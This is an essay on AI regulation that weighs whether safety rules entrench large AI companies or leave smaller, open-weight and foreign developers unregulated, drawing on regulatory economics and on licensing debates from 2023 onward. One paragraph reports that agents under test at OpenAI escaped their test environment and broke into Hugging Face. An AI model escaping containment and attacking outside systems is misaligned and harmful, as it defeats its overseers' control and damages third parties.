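# Top-Down AI Governance: Does It Entrench Large Companies and Leave Smaller Developers Unregulated?

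## What the criticism says and the terms needed to test it

In August 2026 the White House asked the makers of the most capable closed AI models in the United States to submit new models for government testing before release. It exempted open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), including those from Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

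Top-down AI governance is oversight that governments set, or that governments and leading companies agree between them. Oversight can also come from courts, users, professional norms or the communities that build open software. Governments that act on AI safety have mostly taken the top-down approach, and mostly with a few companies. California and New York, for example, require the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Critics say that such rules protect the companies they bind, and that they leave other developers of risky models without oversight.

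### The entrenchment claim

The entrenchment claim is that AI safety rules protect large companies from competition. The usual argument is that rules impose fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with the size of the firm. If a hypothetical rule made every developer spend $2 million a year on audits, reports and legal advice, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, and a company with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%. If F is the fixed cost, R is the firm's revenue and v is the further compliance cost per dollar of revenue, the burden as a share of revenue is F/R + v. As R grows, F/R shrinks towards zero.

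*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece published in The American Conservative in October 2026, states the claim clearly. It criticizes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants regulation to slow the development of the most advanced models. It argues that the burdens he proposes would be "difficult for anyone but deep-pocketed and established players to meet". It gives no estimate of those burdens and relies instead on comparisons to the railways and to the trade associations of the Great Depression.

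Other versions of the claim do not depend on compliance costs. One concerns who writes the rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts the charge. Another version concerns competition between frontier companies, which spend heavily to keep up with each other. The American Conservative's commentator argued that a legal slowdown would let them cut that spending without fear of a more aggressive rival.

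Amodei answered the general charge in a post on X in August 2026. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and cited the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported. He also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of regulation because capability depends so heavily on computing resources. Amodei runs Anthropic, so his account of its motives is weak evidence on its own, but anyone can check an exemption against the text of a law.

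An exemption only partly addresses the complaint about fixed costs. It sets F at zero for firms below the line, but a firm that grows past the line takes on all of F at once. An exemption does not address the complaint about who writes the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected to Amodei's November 2026 proposals because they cover only frontier laboratories with large legal teams. He argued that those incumbents would write the rules and keep others out, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported.

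### The coverage-gap claim

The coverage-gap claim is that AI safety rules miss smaller, open-weight or foreign developers whose models also carry risk. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) applied it to the White House's August exemption, saying it left "a fast-growing slice of the market unmonitored". It also cited a belief among AI experts that open models trail the most advanced closed ones by only months. If so, a capability that prompts a government to test a closed model this spring may appear in an untested model that anyone can download before the end of the year.

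Ramzanali and Lenhart make a similar-sounding complaint that needs separate treatment. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, but call them "wholly incomplete" because they don't address the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search and the trade in personal data. This is a gap in the subjects the laws cover. Closing it would require privacy and competition law, and would not bring any more model developers under safety rules.

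### How the claims pull against each other

Legislators who worry about entrenching large companies will exempt small developers, which lowers those developers' costs but leaves more models outside oversight. If legislators instead extend the rules to everyone to close that gap, a newcomer may have to pay auditors before it has customers.

How severe the tradeoff is depends on whether risk increases with size. If only the largest and most expensive models can do serious damage, a law can exempt nearly every company with little loss of safety. If a model that costs a fraction as much can do the same damage a few months later, each exemption could leave a dangerous model unregulated. Much of the dispute over AI safety rules comes down to this factual question, although the participants more often argue about each other's motives.

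Both claims can also be true of the same law. A rule might impose heavy costs on a young American company and not bind a stronger Chinese one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, takes roughly this position. It argues that the proposals would restrict American frontier companies and keep foreign models out of the American market, but leave Chinese laboratories free to continue their work.

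Amodei favours grading the duties by capability. Frontier models would face more rigorous tests than models behind the frontier, and open-weight models would be tested as they approach it. This reduces the trade-off but does not remove it, because someone has to assess a model's capability before deciding which tests it needs, and that assessment also costs money.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic's Mythos is an example. In April 2026 the company warned that Mythos was good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected partners. "Frontier" has no single legal meaning. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House looks at performance on tests of hacking and cybersecurity, and that this standard is likely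 to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might leave out Meta and SpaceX.

Many laws instead use training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply. The European Union set one at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York chose 10^26. A critic quoted by Hot Air put the actual frontier in late 2026 at about 10^27, a hundred times the European figure. Compute is useful as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold covers more and more companies as computing gets cheaper. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety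 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Raising the threshold would spare those companies, but it would also exempt any risky model that falls between the old threshold and the new one.

The SB 53 revenue line is an entity-based threshold, meaning it is based on the company rather than on a single model. Such a threshold can cover a rich company with a modest model and exempt a poor company with a powerful one.

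An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is an example. Anthropic's Claude is closed, meaning customers can send it requests but the company keeps the weights. This difference affects what a regulator can ask of a developer. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model from service. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release but cannot recall the copies afterwards, and users can remove built-in safeguards.

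A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. The August testing request relies on such promises. Anthropic's example is looser still, because the company made its promise publicly and on its own initiative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic committed to taking in outside evaluators with access like that of an employee, and has begun working with them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the AI companies were doing useful things with their evaluators but were not giving them the full access promised. Because no law backs the promise, an evaluator who gets less access than promised has nobody to appeal to. A company may still find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the White House's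 tests would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. The nearest recent proposal is Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block or pull models that pose unacceptable risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* notes that he modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft safety regulator. A power to block is not quite licensing, because a developer might be able to go ahead unless the agency objected, whereas a licence applicant must wait for approval. Sacks treats the two as much the same in practice, and compared pre-release approval to a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Such a delay works like a fixed cost because a company with other products to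 sell can wait more easily than one whose only product is in the queue.

An incumbent is a company already established at the top of a market, here mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies disagree about regulation. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a national self-regulatory body for AI similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national regulator was a flawed idea.

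### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

The coverage-gap claim names smaller, open-weight and foreign developers together, and the public debate often merges them. They are different companies with different problems.

A developer can be small, foreign, open-weight or an incumbent, and some fit more than one of these descriptions. Argil, which came out of the start-up programme Y Combinator and sells AI video tools, is small. Nvidia, the chip maker, publishes open-weight models and is one of the largest companies in the world. Moonshot is foreign from the American point of view and also publishes open weights. Calling it a "start-up" understates its resources, since The Straits Times put its computing agreement with the Chinese company Alibaba at about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral is French and makes open-weight models. OpenAI, an incumbent, has released open-weight models alongside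 its closed ones.

The distinction matters because each exemption spares different companies. A revenue threshold would spare Argil but cover Nvidia. An exemption for open weights, such as the White House's, spares Nvidia and Moonshot but not a small company that keeps its model closed. A law that binds only American developers does not cover Moonshot or Mistral, however low its threshold. Even a law that covers foreign developers can fail in practice. Hot Air's commentator doubts that any Chinese company would let Western auditors into its laboratories.

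Arguments therefore go wrong when they use facts about one kind of company to justify rules for another. It would be a mistake, for example, to require audits of a company like Argil because Moonshot's models are strong, or to exempt Nvidia because startups have small budgets.

### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence would support the entrenchment claim: firms leaving the market or never entering it because of a rule, leading companies gaining market share, and compliance costs taking a much larger part of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's.

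None of these is easy to interpret. Companies that were never founded leave no record, so researchers have to compare the number of new firms, or the investment in them, between places with the rule and places without it. They can also look for developers who keep their revenue or training compute just under a threshold. Departures also need careful interpretation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that overregulation can lead firms to move their activity to less regulated jurisdictions. Such a move would count towards the entrenchment claim at home and also widen the coverage gap, since the firm would go on building models elsewhere.

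Market shares are the hardest evidence to interpret. If Amodei is right that the cost of computing concentrates the industry, the largest companies will gain market share with or without safety rules. A rise in their shares after a law takes effect would be little evidence that the law caused it, unless the shares rose faster than before or faster than in comparable markets where the law does not apply.

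Critics most often cite weaker evidence, that incumbents ask for regulation and help to draft it. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes rules as long as it has designed them. That is a good reason to read a draft closely, but it does not show how the draft would affect competitors. There is also a case for involving the companies. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected views on both sides. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, said that AI companies should be subject to regulation and should not write it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in effect that governments know too little about the technology to write workable rules without the companies.

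Evidence for the coverage gap would be a dangerous capability in a model whose developer no rule covers, or actual harm done with such a model. General performance scores are only a hint. According to a report quoted by Hot Air, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. Those scores suggest the two are similarly useful for everyday tasks, but they don't show whether the Chinese model can find software weaknesses as Mythos can, or help someone make a biological weapon.

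The best-known incident of 2026 does not support the claim either. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI is a large American developer, and the models involved were closed. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack because the safeguards in closed models interfered with the work. Supporters of open models take this as proof that defenders need them. Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and one incident is not enough to settle the disagreement.

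Developers outside the rules may not have to look for dangers in their models or publish what they find, so the fact that few have been reported is weak evidence of safety. This is less of a problem for open-weight models such as Moonshot's, because independent researchers can download and test them without asking the company. To test a small company's closed model, researchers depend on whatever access the company chooses to sell or grant.

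## What earlier regulation showed about large and small firms

Most AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, so both sides of the dispute use evidence from older industries. Economists have a theory of why large firms might want regulation, and they have tested parts of it on industries including trucking, tobacco and online advertising.

### Why an industry might want regulation

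In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Only the state can compel people, and an industry can use that power by asking for subsidies, limits on new firms, measures against substitute products, or control of prices.

Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer limits on new firms to cash subsidies. If a government subsidizes every oil refiner, new refiners will open to collect the subsidy and each will receive less. A limit on entry keeps the gain with existing firms. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal deposit insurers had used their powers to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. In trucking, firms filed more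 than 5,000 licence applications a year, but the number of licensed carriers fell even as the freight they hauled grew.

He argues that voters put up with this because the cost is spread across so many people. By his figures, limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner that gains millions will pay for campaigns and lobbyists. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

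Stigler's evidence is more mixed than his best-known sentence suggests. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. An industry can therefore obtain a regulation without its largest members getting the best terms. He also expected large occupations concentrated in cities to obtain licensing laws earlier than others, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A later reassessment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses.

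Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, has proposed a milder version, in which a rule can make the public safer and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises it. American drug regulators require proof that a new medicine is safe and effective, and established companies can afford to provide it more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. On this view, AI safety rules could be worth having even if they reduce competition somewhat.

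### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler mostly wrote about industries acting together. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how one firm can gain at the expense of others in the same industry. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its rivals loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, because they produce less and the firm can then charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

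The model has a dominant firm and a group of small rivals who take the market price as given. A rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC and its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) by ΔMC. The dominant firm is sure to gain if

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εs measures how strongly the rivals increase their output when it does.

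Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1%, and the same rise leads rivals to produce 2% more. The right-hand side is then 2, so the dominant firm gains if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice the increase in its own average cost. If the firm has 80% of the market, the figure rises to 3.5, because the rivals supply less of the market and their higher costs raise the price less. A firm with a larger market share thus has less to gain from raising its rivals' costs.

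The formula concerns marginal costs, but critics of AI rules usually complain about fixed costs. An annual audit costs the same whether a startup has ten customers or eleven, so it gives the startup no reason to raise its price. Salop and Scheffman also mention that fixed costs can harm competition if they raise average costs so much that some rivals leave and others never enter. A fixed compliance cost that every developer can afford would reduce profits but not the number of competitors.

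### How to show that capture has happened

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) argues that critics should meet a strict standard of proof before alleging capture. They must state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did something that plausibly caused it. David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is incomplete by this standard, because it concerns the company's strategy and doesn't specify what a law in the public interest would have contained.

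Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes Congress has passed. If an agency enforces a statute in a way that suits the industry and defeats the statute's purpose, that is evidence of capture. The method works less well for AI, where the complaint is often that companies influenced the statute itself.

Capture can also make rules weaker. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms work to make a regulation or its enforcement less strict than the public interest requires. Suppose a bill requires developers to hire independent auditors, and the largest companies persuade legislators to accept a self-assessment instead. The public gets less protection, but small developers also save the auditor's fee, which lowers the barrier that the entrenchment claim is about. When a large AI company lobbies to soften a bill,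 this may therefore be good evidence of capture but poor evidence that the company wanted costly rules to keep competitors out.

Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, in which a regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it does less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If they are right, industry influence on a safety law is more often a reason to amend the law than to repeal it.

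### Fixed costs and exemptions

The burden of a fixed compliance cost depends on a firm's size and on whether the law exempts small firms. The table assumes a cost of $2 million a year and shows it as a share of revenue, with no exemption and with an exemption for firms below $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
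|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $100 million | 2% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm in the table pays a thousand times the share of its revenue that the largest firm pays. With it, the burden is heaviest for a firm that has just reached $500 million in revenue, which pays 0.4%, twenty times the share that a $10 billion firm pays. The exemption therefore removes the entire burden for startups but doesn't help mid-sized challengers.

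It also gives a firm just below the line a reason to stay there. Suppose the firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. It earns about $50 million whether its revenue is $499 million or $500 million, but at $500 million it must also pay $2 million for compliance. Its revenue has to reach about $520 million before its profit recovers. A firm growing by 4% a year would take a year to get there, so it might prefer to wait. If revenue is doubling every year, as it might at a successful AI company, the same growth takes about three weeks and the firm has little reason to delay.

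A higher compliance cost would make stopping at $499 million much more attractive. If obeying the law cost $50 million a year, the same firm would need revenue of $1 billion before growth paid off. The owners could also sell to a larger company. A buyer that already complies with the law has a compliance department, so taking over the small firm's products may add little to its compliance costs. An exemption meant to protect small competitors could then encourage some of them to sell to incumbents as they approach the revenue threshold.

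### French firms with 49 employees

France offers the best-known evidence that firms respond to such thresholds. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50. They estimated the cost of the laws by comparing this pattern with the distribution of firm sizes that an economic model would predict without the laws.

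The estimated cost of the regulation was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated total loss was about 3.4% of France's GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the loss comes from productive firms staying smaller than they should be, or from wages not adjusting, which leaves people without work.

The French case supports the worry about thresholds but goes against the entrenchment claim. Garicano and his co-authors found that workers lost most from the laws, large firms lost somewhat, and small firms gained. Small firms are exempt from the duties and also benefit when larger firms hire less and wages fall. A law that applies only above a certain size can therefore burden established firms and help their smaller competitors, while discouraging those competitors from growing.

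The French burden acts like a tax on each worker, so it remains significant for a firm with 5,000 employees. The comparison with AI laws is limited because the cost of writing a safety framework is largely fixed and soon becomes small relative to a growing company's revenue. AI developers should therefore be less likely to stay just below a revenue threshold than French firms are to stay at 49 employees, unless compliance turns out to be very expensive.

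### Websites and apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. It applies to firms of almost any size, so it shows the effects of a broad law that gives small firms little relief from its requirements.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than the small ones, and Johnson and colleagues calculated that concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

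Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to others. Johnson and colleagues found that the change came from websites' own choice of vendors. Requests for users' consent, which might have favored familiar companies, did not account for it. A website takes a legal risk with each vendor it shares visitors' data with, so its owners might reasonably drop an obscure vendor and keep Google, even if both obey the law equally well.

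By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors that websites used and market concentration had returned to about their earlier levels overall, but the change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Supporters of regulation can say that the market recovered within months. Critics can answer that websites went back to their old habits once they saw little enforcement, and that large vendors kept their gains where regulators were paying attention. The persistence in advertising makes the critics' reading plausible, but this evidence comes from a single category, where Google and Facebook were already exceptionally strong.

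In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they also estimated that total app use and the benefit to consumers would be about a third lower in the long run.

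The exits alone would be weak evidence of harm to competition, because the figures count apps rather than companies and many apps in the store have hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more serious. Nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so a law that discourages thousands of ordinary apps may also discourage a few excellent ones. The figures are hard to check against a comparison group, since the Play Store is global and almost any app might have European users. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that firms stayed out of a market they might have entered, which is the kind of evidence the entrenchment claim needs.

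### Which firms lobby for regulation

When the US Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was the bill's strongest supporter in the industry. Smaller cigarette companies opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, asked whether large firms typically support regulation that smaller firms oppose.

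In their model, a rule that raises fixed costs reduces every firm's profit, but it also drives out the least profitable firms, whose customers go to the firms that remain. A large firm can gain more from these customers than it spends on compliance. The model therefore predicts that large firms will support such rules, but that firms of every size will oppose a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold, as a cigarette tax does.

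Macedoni and Weinberger tested this using the reports that American companies must file about their lobbying. Companies seldom state plainly in these reports whether they want stricter rules. One that reports "support" for a resolution may be supporting an attempt to overturn a pollution rule. The researchers classified a sample of reports by hand, then trained a machine-learning program on it to classify the rest, more than 20,000 in all. They report that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than a firm at the 25th with the same amount of capital. The link is strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs are mostly fixed. It remains when they account for other motives, such as a wish to shape the rules or to look responsible.

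Larger firms are more favourable to regulation in every version of this research, but the strength of the tendency depends on how a program classifies short, often ambiguous reports. In an earlier draft, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), the main estimate implied that a firm with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. The difference from the later estimate probably has much to do with how the reports were classified. The draft's program counted about 97% of the reports with a clear position as supporting regulation, while the researchers had counted about 79% in the sample they read themselves. When nearly every report counts as support, firm size can explain little. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, an account of the research by Klement on Investing, gives the share as about two-thirds.

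The sample also leaves out most of the firms that the entrenchment claim is about. The researchers needed financial data, so they matched the lobbying reports to publicly listed companies. A "small" firm in this study is a small listed company that lobbies, and a startup with thirty employees would not appear.

Macedoni and Weinberger also find that industries with growing regulation lose more small firms and tend to become more concentrated, but they say this does not prove the regulation caused the closures. A declining industry might attract new rules and lose small firms for the same reason.

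Other research shows that lobbying can change the law. Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, found that mergers among American car dealers increased the industry's lobbying by about 70%, and that a bill the dealers supported became 7 percentage points more likely to pass. A company that owns many dealerships keeps more of the benefit of a favourable law, so it has more reason to lobby. The same reasoning applies to advanced AI, where a few companies would get most of the benefit of a favourable law. However, the car dealers wanted favourable laws of any kind, and such laws need not be strict.

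### Applying the findings to AI

Stigler's evidence on entry comes from agencies that could refuse a newcomer permission to operate, so it is most relevant to proposals for licensing AI developers or letting an agency block a model before release. The airline board's record is weak evidence about a law that requires a company to publish a safety framework, because such a law gives officials no comparable power to turn a newcomer away.

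Computing costs make AI different from most of the industries in these studies. A person can write a mobile app at home, so a new legal expense may determine whether the app is released. If training a frontier model costs $500 million, compliance costs of $2 million add 0.4%, and most developers who could raise $500 million could probably raise another $2 million. Revenue is also a misleading measure for such companies. For a laboratory with $10 million in revenue and $500 million from investors, $2 million is 20% of revenue but a very small part of the budget. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for companies that adapt existing models or build small ones, if the law covers them.

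If the law exempts a dominant firm's rivals, it adds nothing to their marginal costs, so the left-hand side of Salop and Scheffman's condition is zero and the condition fails. The dominant firm pays for compliance, and its exempt rivals can undercut it. An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals would have to seek a law with a low threshold, or one whose threshold many rivals would soon cross. The level of the threshold, and whether it rises over time, are therefore better evidence of a proposal's effect on competition than which company supports it.

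The GDPR studies suggest that large companies could gain even if small developers are exempt. European websites dropped small vendors because they feared legal trouble of their own. A hospital or bank that uses AI may likewise choose a supplier that publishes a safety framework and submits to outside tests over an exempt startup that does neither. The startup would save the cost of compliance but miss the reputation that comes with it. Carvão and colleagues note that common standards can also expand a market. If an inexpensive safety test became widely accepted, a small developer could use it to reassure customers who don't know the company.

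The lobbying research gives a less definite prediction. Macedoni and Weinberger found that firms with heavy debts, or with expensive equipment that is hard to put to another use, tend to oppose regulation, while firms whose value lies in intellectual property tend to support it. AI companies have some of both traits. Their models are intellectual property, but they also depend on data centres that cost billions of dollars. If a rule delays a model, however, the owner of a data centre can rent it out. Size cannot explain why the head of Google's AI laboratory and the head of Meta disagreed about a national regulator, since both companies are among the largest in the world.

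Dickinson's remedy is to rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, rather than laws written for a particular technology. Companies would then have fewer technical details of legislation to influence. But court cases also have fixed costs. A large company has lawyers on staff, while a startup may spend more defending a single lawsuit than it would on a year of compliance with the hypothetical $2 million rule.

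## Voluntary commitments and calls for licensing, 2023 to May 2024

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Congress did not pass a licensing law. Over the following year the leading companies made voluntary commitments instead, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul.

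### Altman's proposal

Sam Altman wanted an American or international agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He also told the senators that a new law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, that could train and deploy the large models behind generative AI.

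This threshold would have exempted almost every startup in 2023. But it was based on a model's capability, so a small company that built a powerful model would still have needed permission from an agency that would probably have relied on the company's larger rivals for advice. Dickinson points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from those who have it, and in AI those are mostly the dominant companies.

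The effect of a licence would also have depended on its terms. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it offered its most capable models through its own services, which allowed it to monitor for misuse. A licence requiring both practices would have changed little for OpenAI, but a developer of open-weight models could not have complied.

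IBM took a different position from OpenAI at the same hearing. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, a company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to test it for bias and other harms, but a developer would not need a licence to train a model.

### The case for licensing

That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers. They noted that they and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim.

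Their argument for licensing starts from three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. Models also spread quickly, because people can steal, leak or copy them. A licence lets the government check for these dangers before they cause harm, as it does with new medicines and aircraft, whereas a fine punishes the developer only afterwards.

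The paper considers licences at two stages. A developer applying for a deployment licence would have to show that its model met safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough, because a thief could steal the model or the developer could use it internally before its release, so they suggested that a development licence might also be necessary. To get one, a company might have to show that it could protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

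"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a July 2023 paper, would license only the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation of leading models might be dangerous enough to regulate.

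The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents and recommends that governments counter this. For smaller organisations, it mainly suggests subsidies and other support to limit compliance costs. A subsidy could pay for an audit, but the wait for a licence might cost more. If a startup spends $3 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month wait costs it $18 million, even if the government pays for every audit.

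Licensing would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that when tests left notable uncertainty about a model's severe risks, the developer could restrict the transfer of its weights to high-risk parties and monitor it for perhaps 12 months. A company cannot do this with weights that anyone can download, so in practice it would have had to keep the model closed until the monitoring ended.

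### The objections to licensing

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and later invested in AI startups. In October 2023, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and accused them of encouraging fears of human extinction to get burdensome rules passed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He warned that restrictions on open models would leave a few companies in control of AI.

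Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar argument in June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his comparison, the bootleggers were AI executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source competitors.

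These critics had reason to worry about open models. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing system under which the government could stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Such a system would have prevented a company such as Meta from publishing the weights of its strongest models.

The critics had commercial interests too. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in AI startups. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, because the accusations seem to serve the companies' own interests. Their examples include LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone who doubts Altman's support for licensing because of his interests has the same reason to doubt these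 critics' opposition to it.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically possible and whether a government could administer them. They warned that a rule might fail to solve the problem it was meant for, or might advance one goal at the expense of another. A licensing system, for example, could reduce competition without making models safer if officials could not reliably recognise a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues themselves described the available tests for dangerous capabilities as being at an early stage. The early state of these tests was a good reason to delay licensing in 2023, however sincere its supporters were.

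### Does a rule serve the companies that ask for it?

Altman's support for licensing shows at most that he thought OpenAI could tolerate it. Whether licensing would have protected OpenAI depended largely on the threshold for needing a licence. His opening statement gave no figure, so nobody could estimate how many rivals would have needed one.

Wei and colleagues looked for better evidence of what AI companies wanted by holding 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked what AI companies wanted from policy, showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence government, and asked which mattered most in AI.

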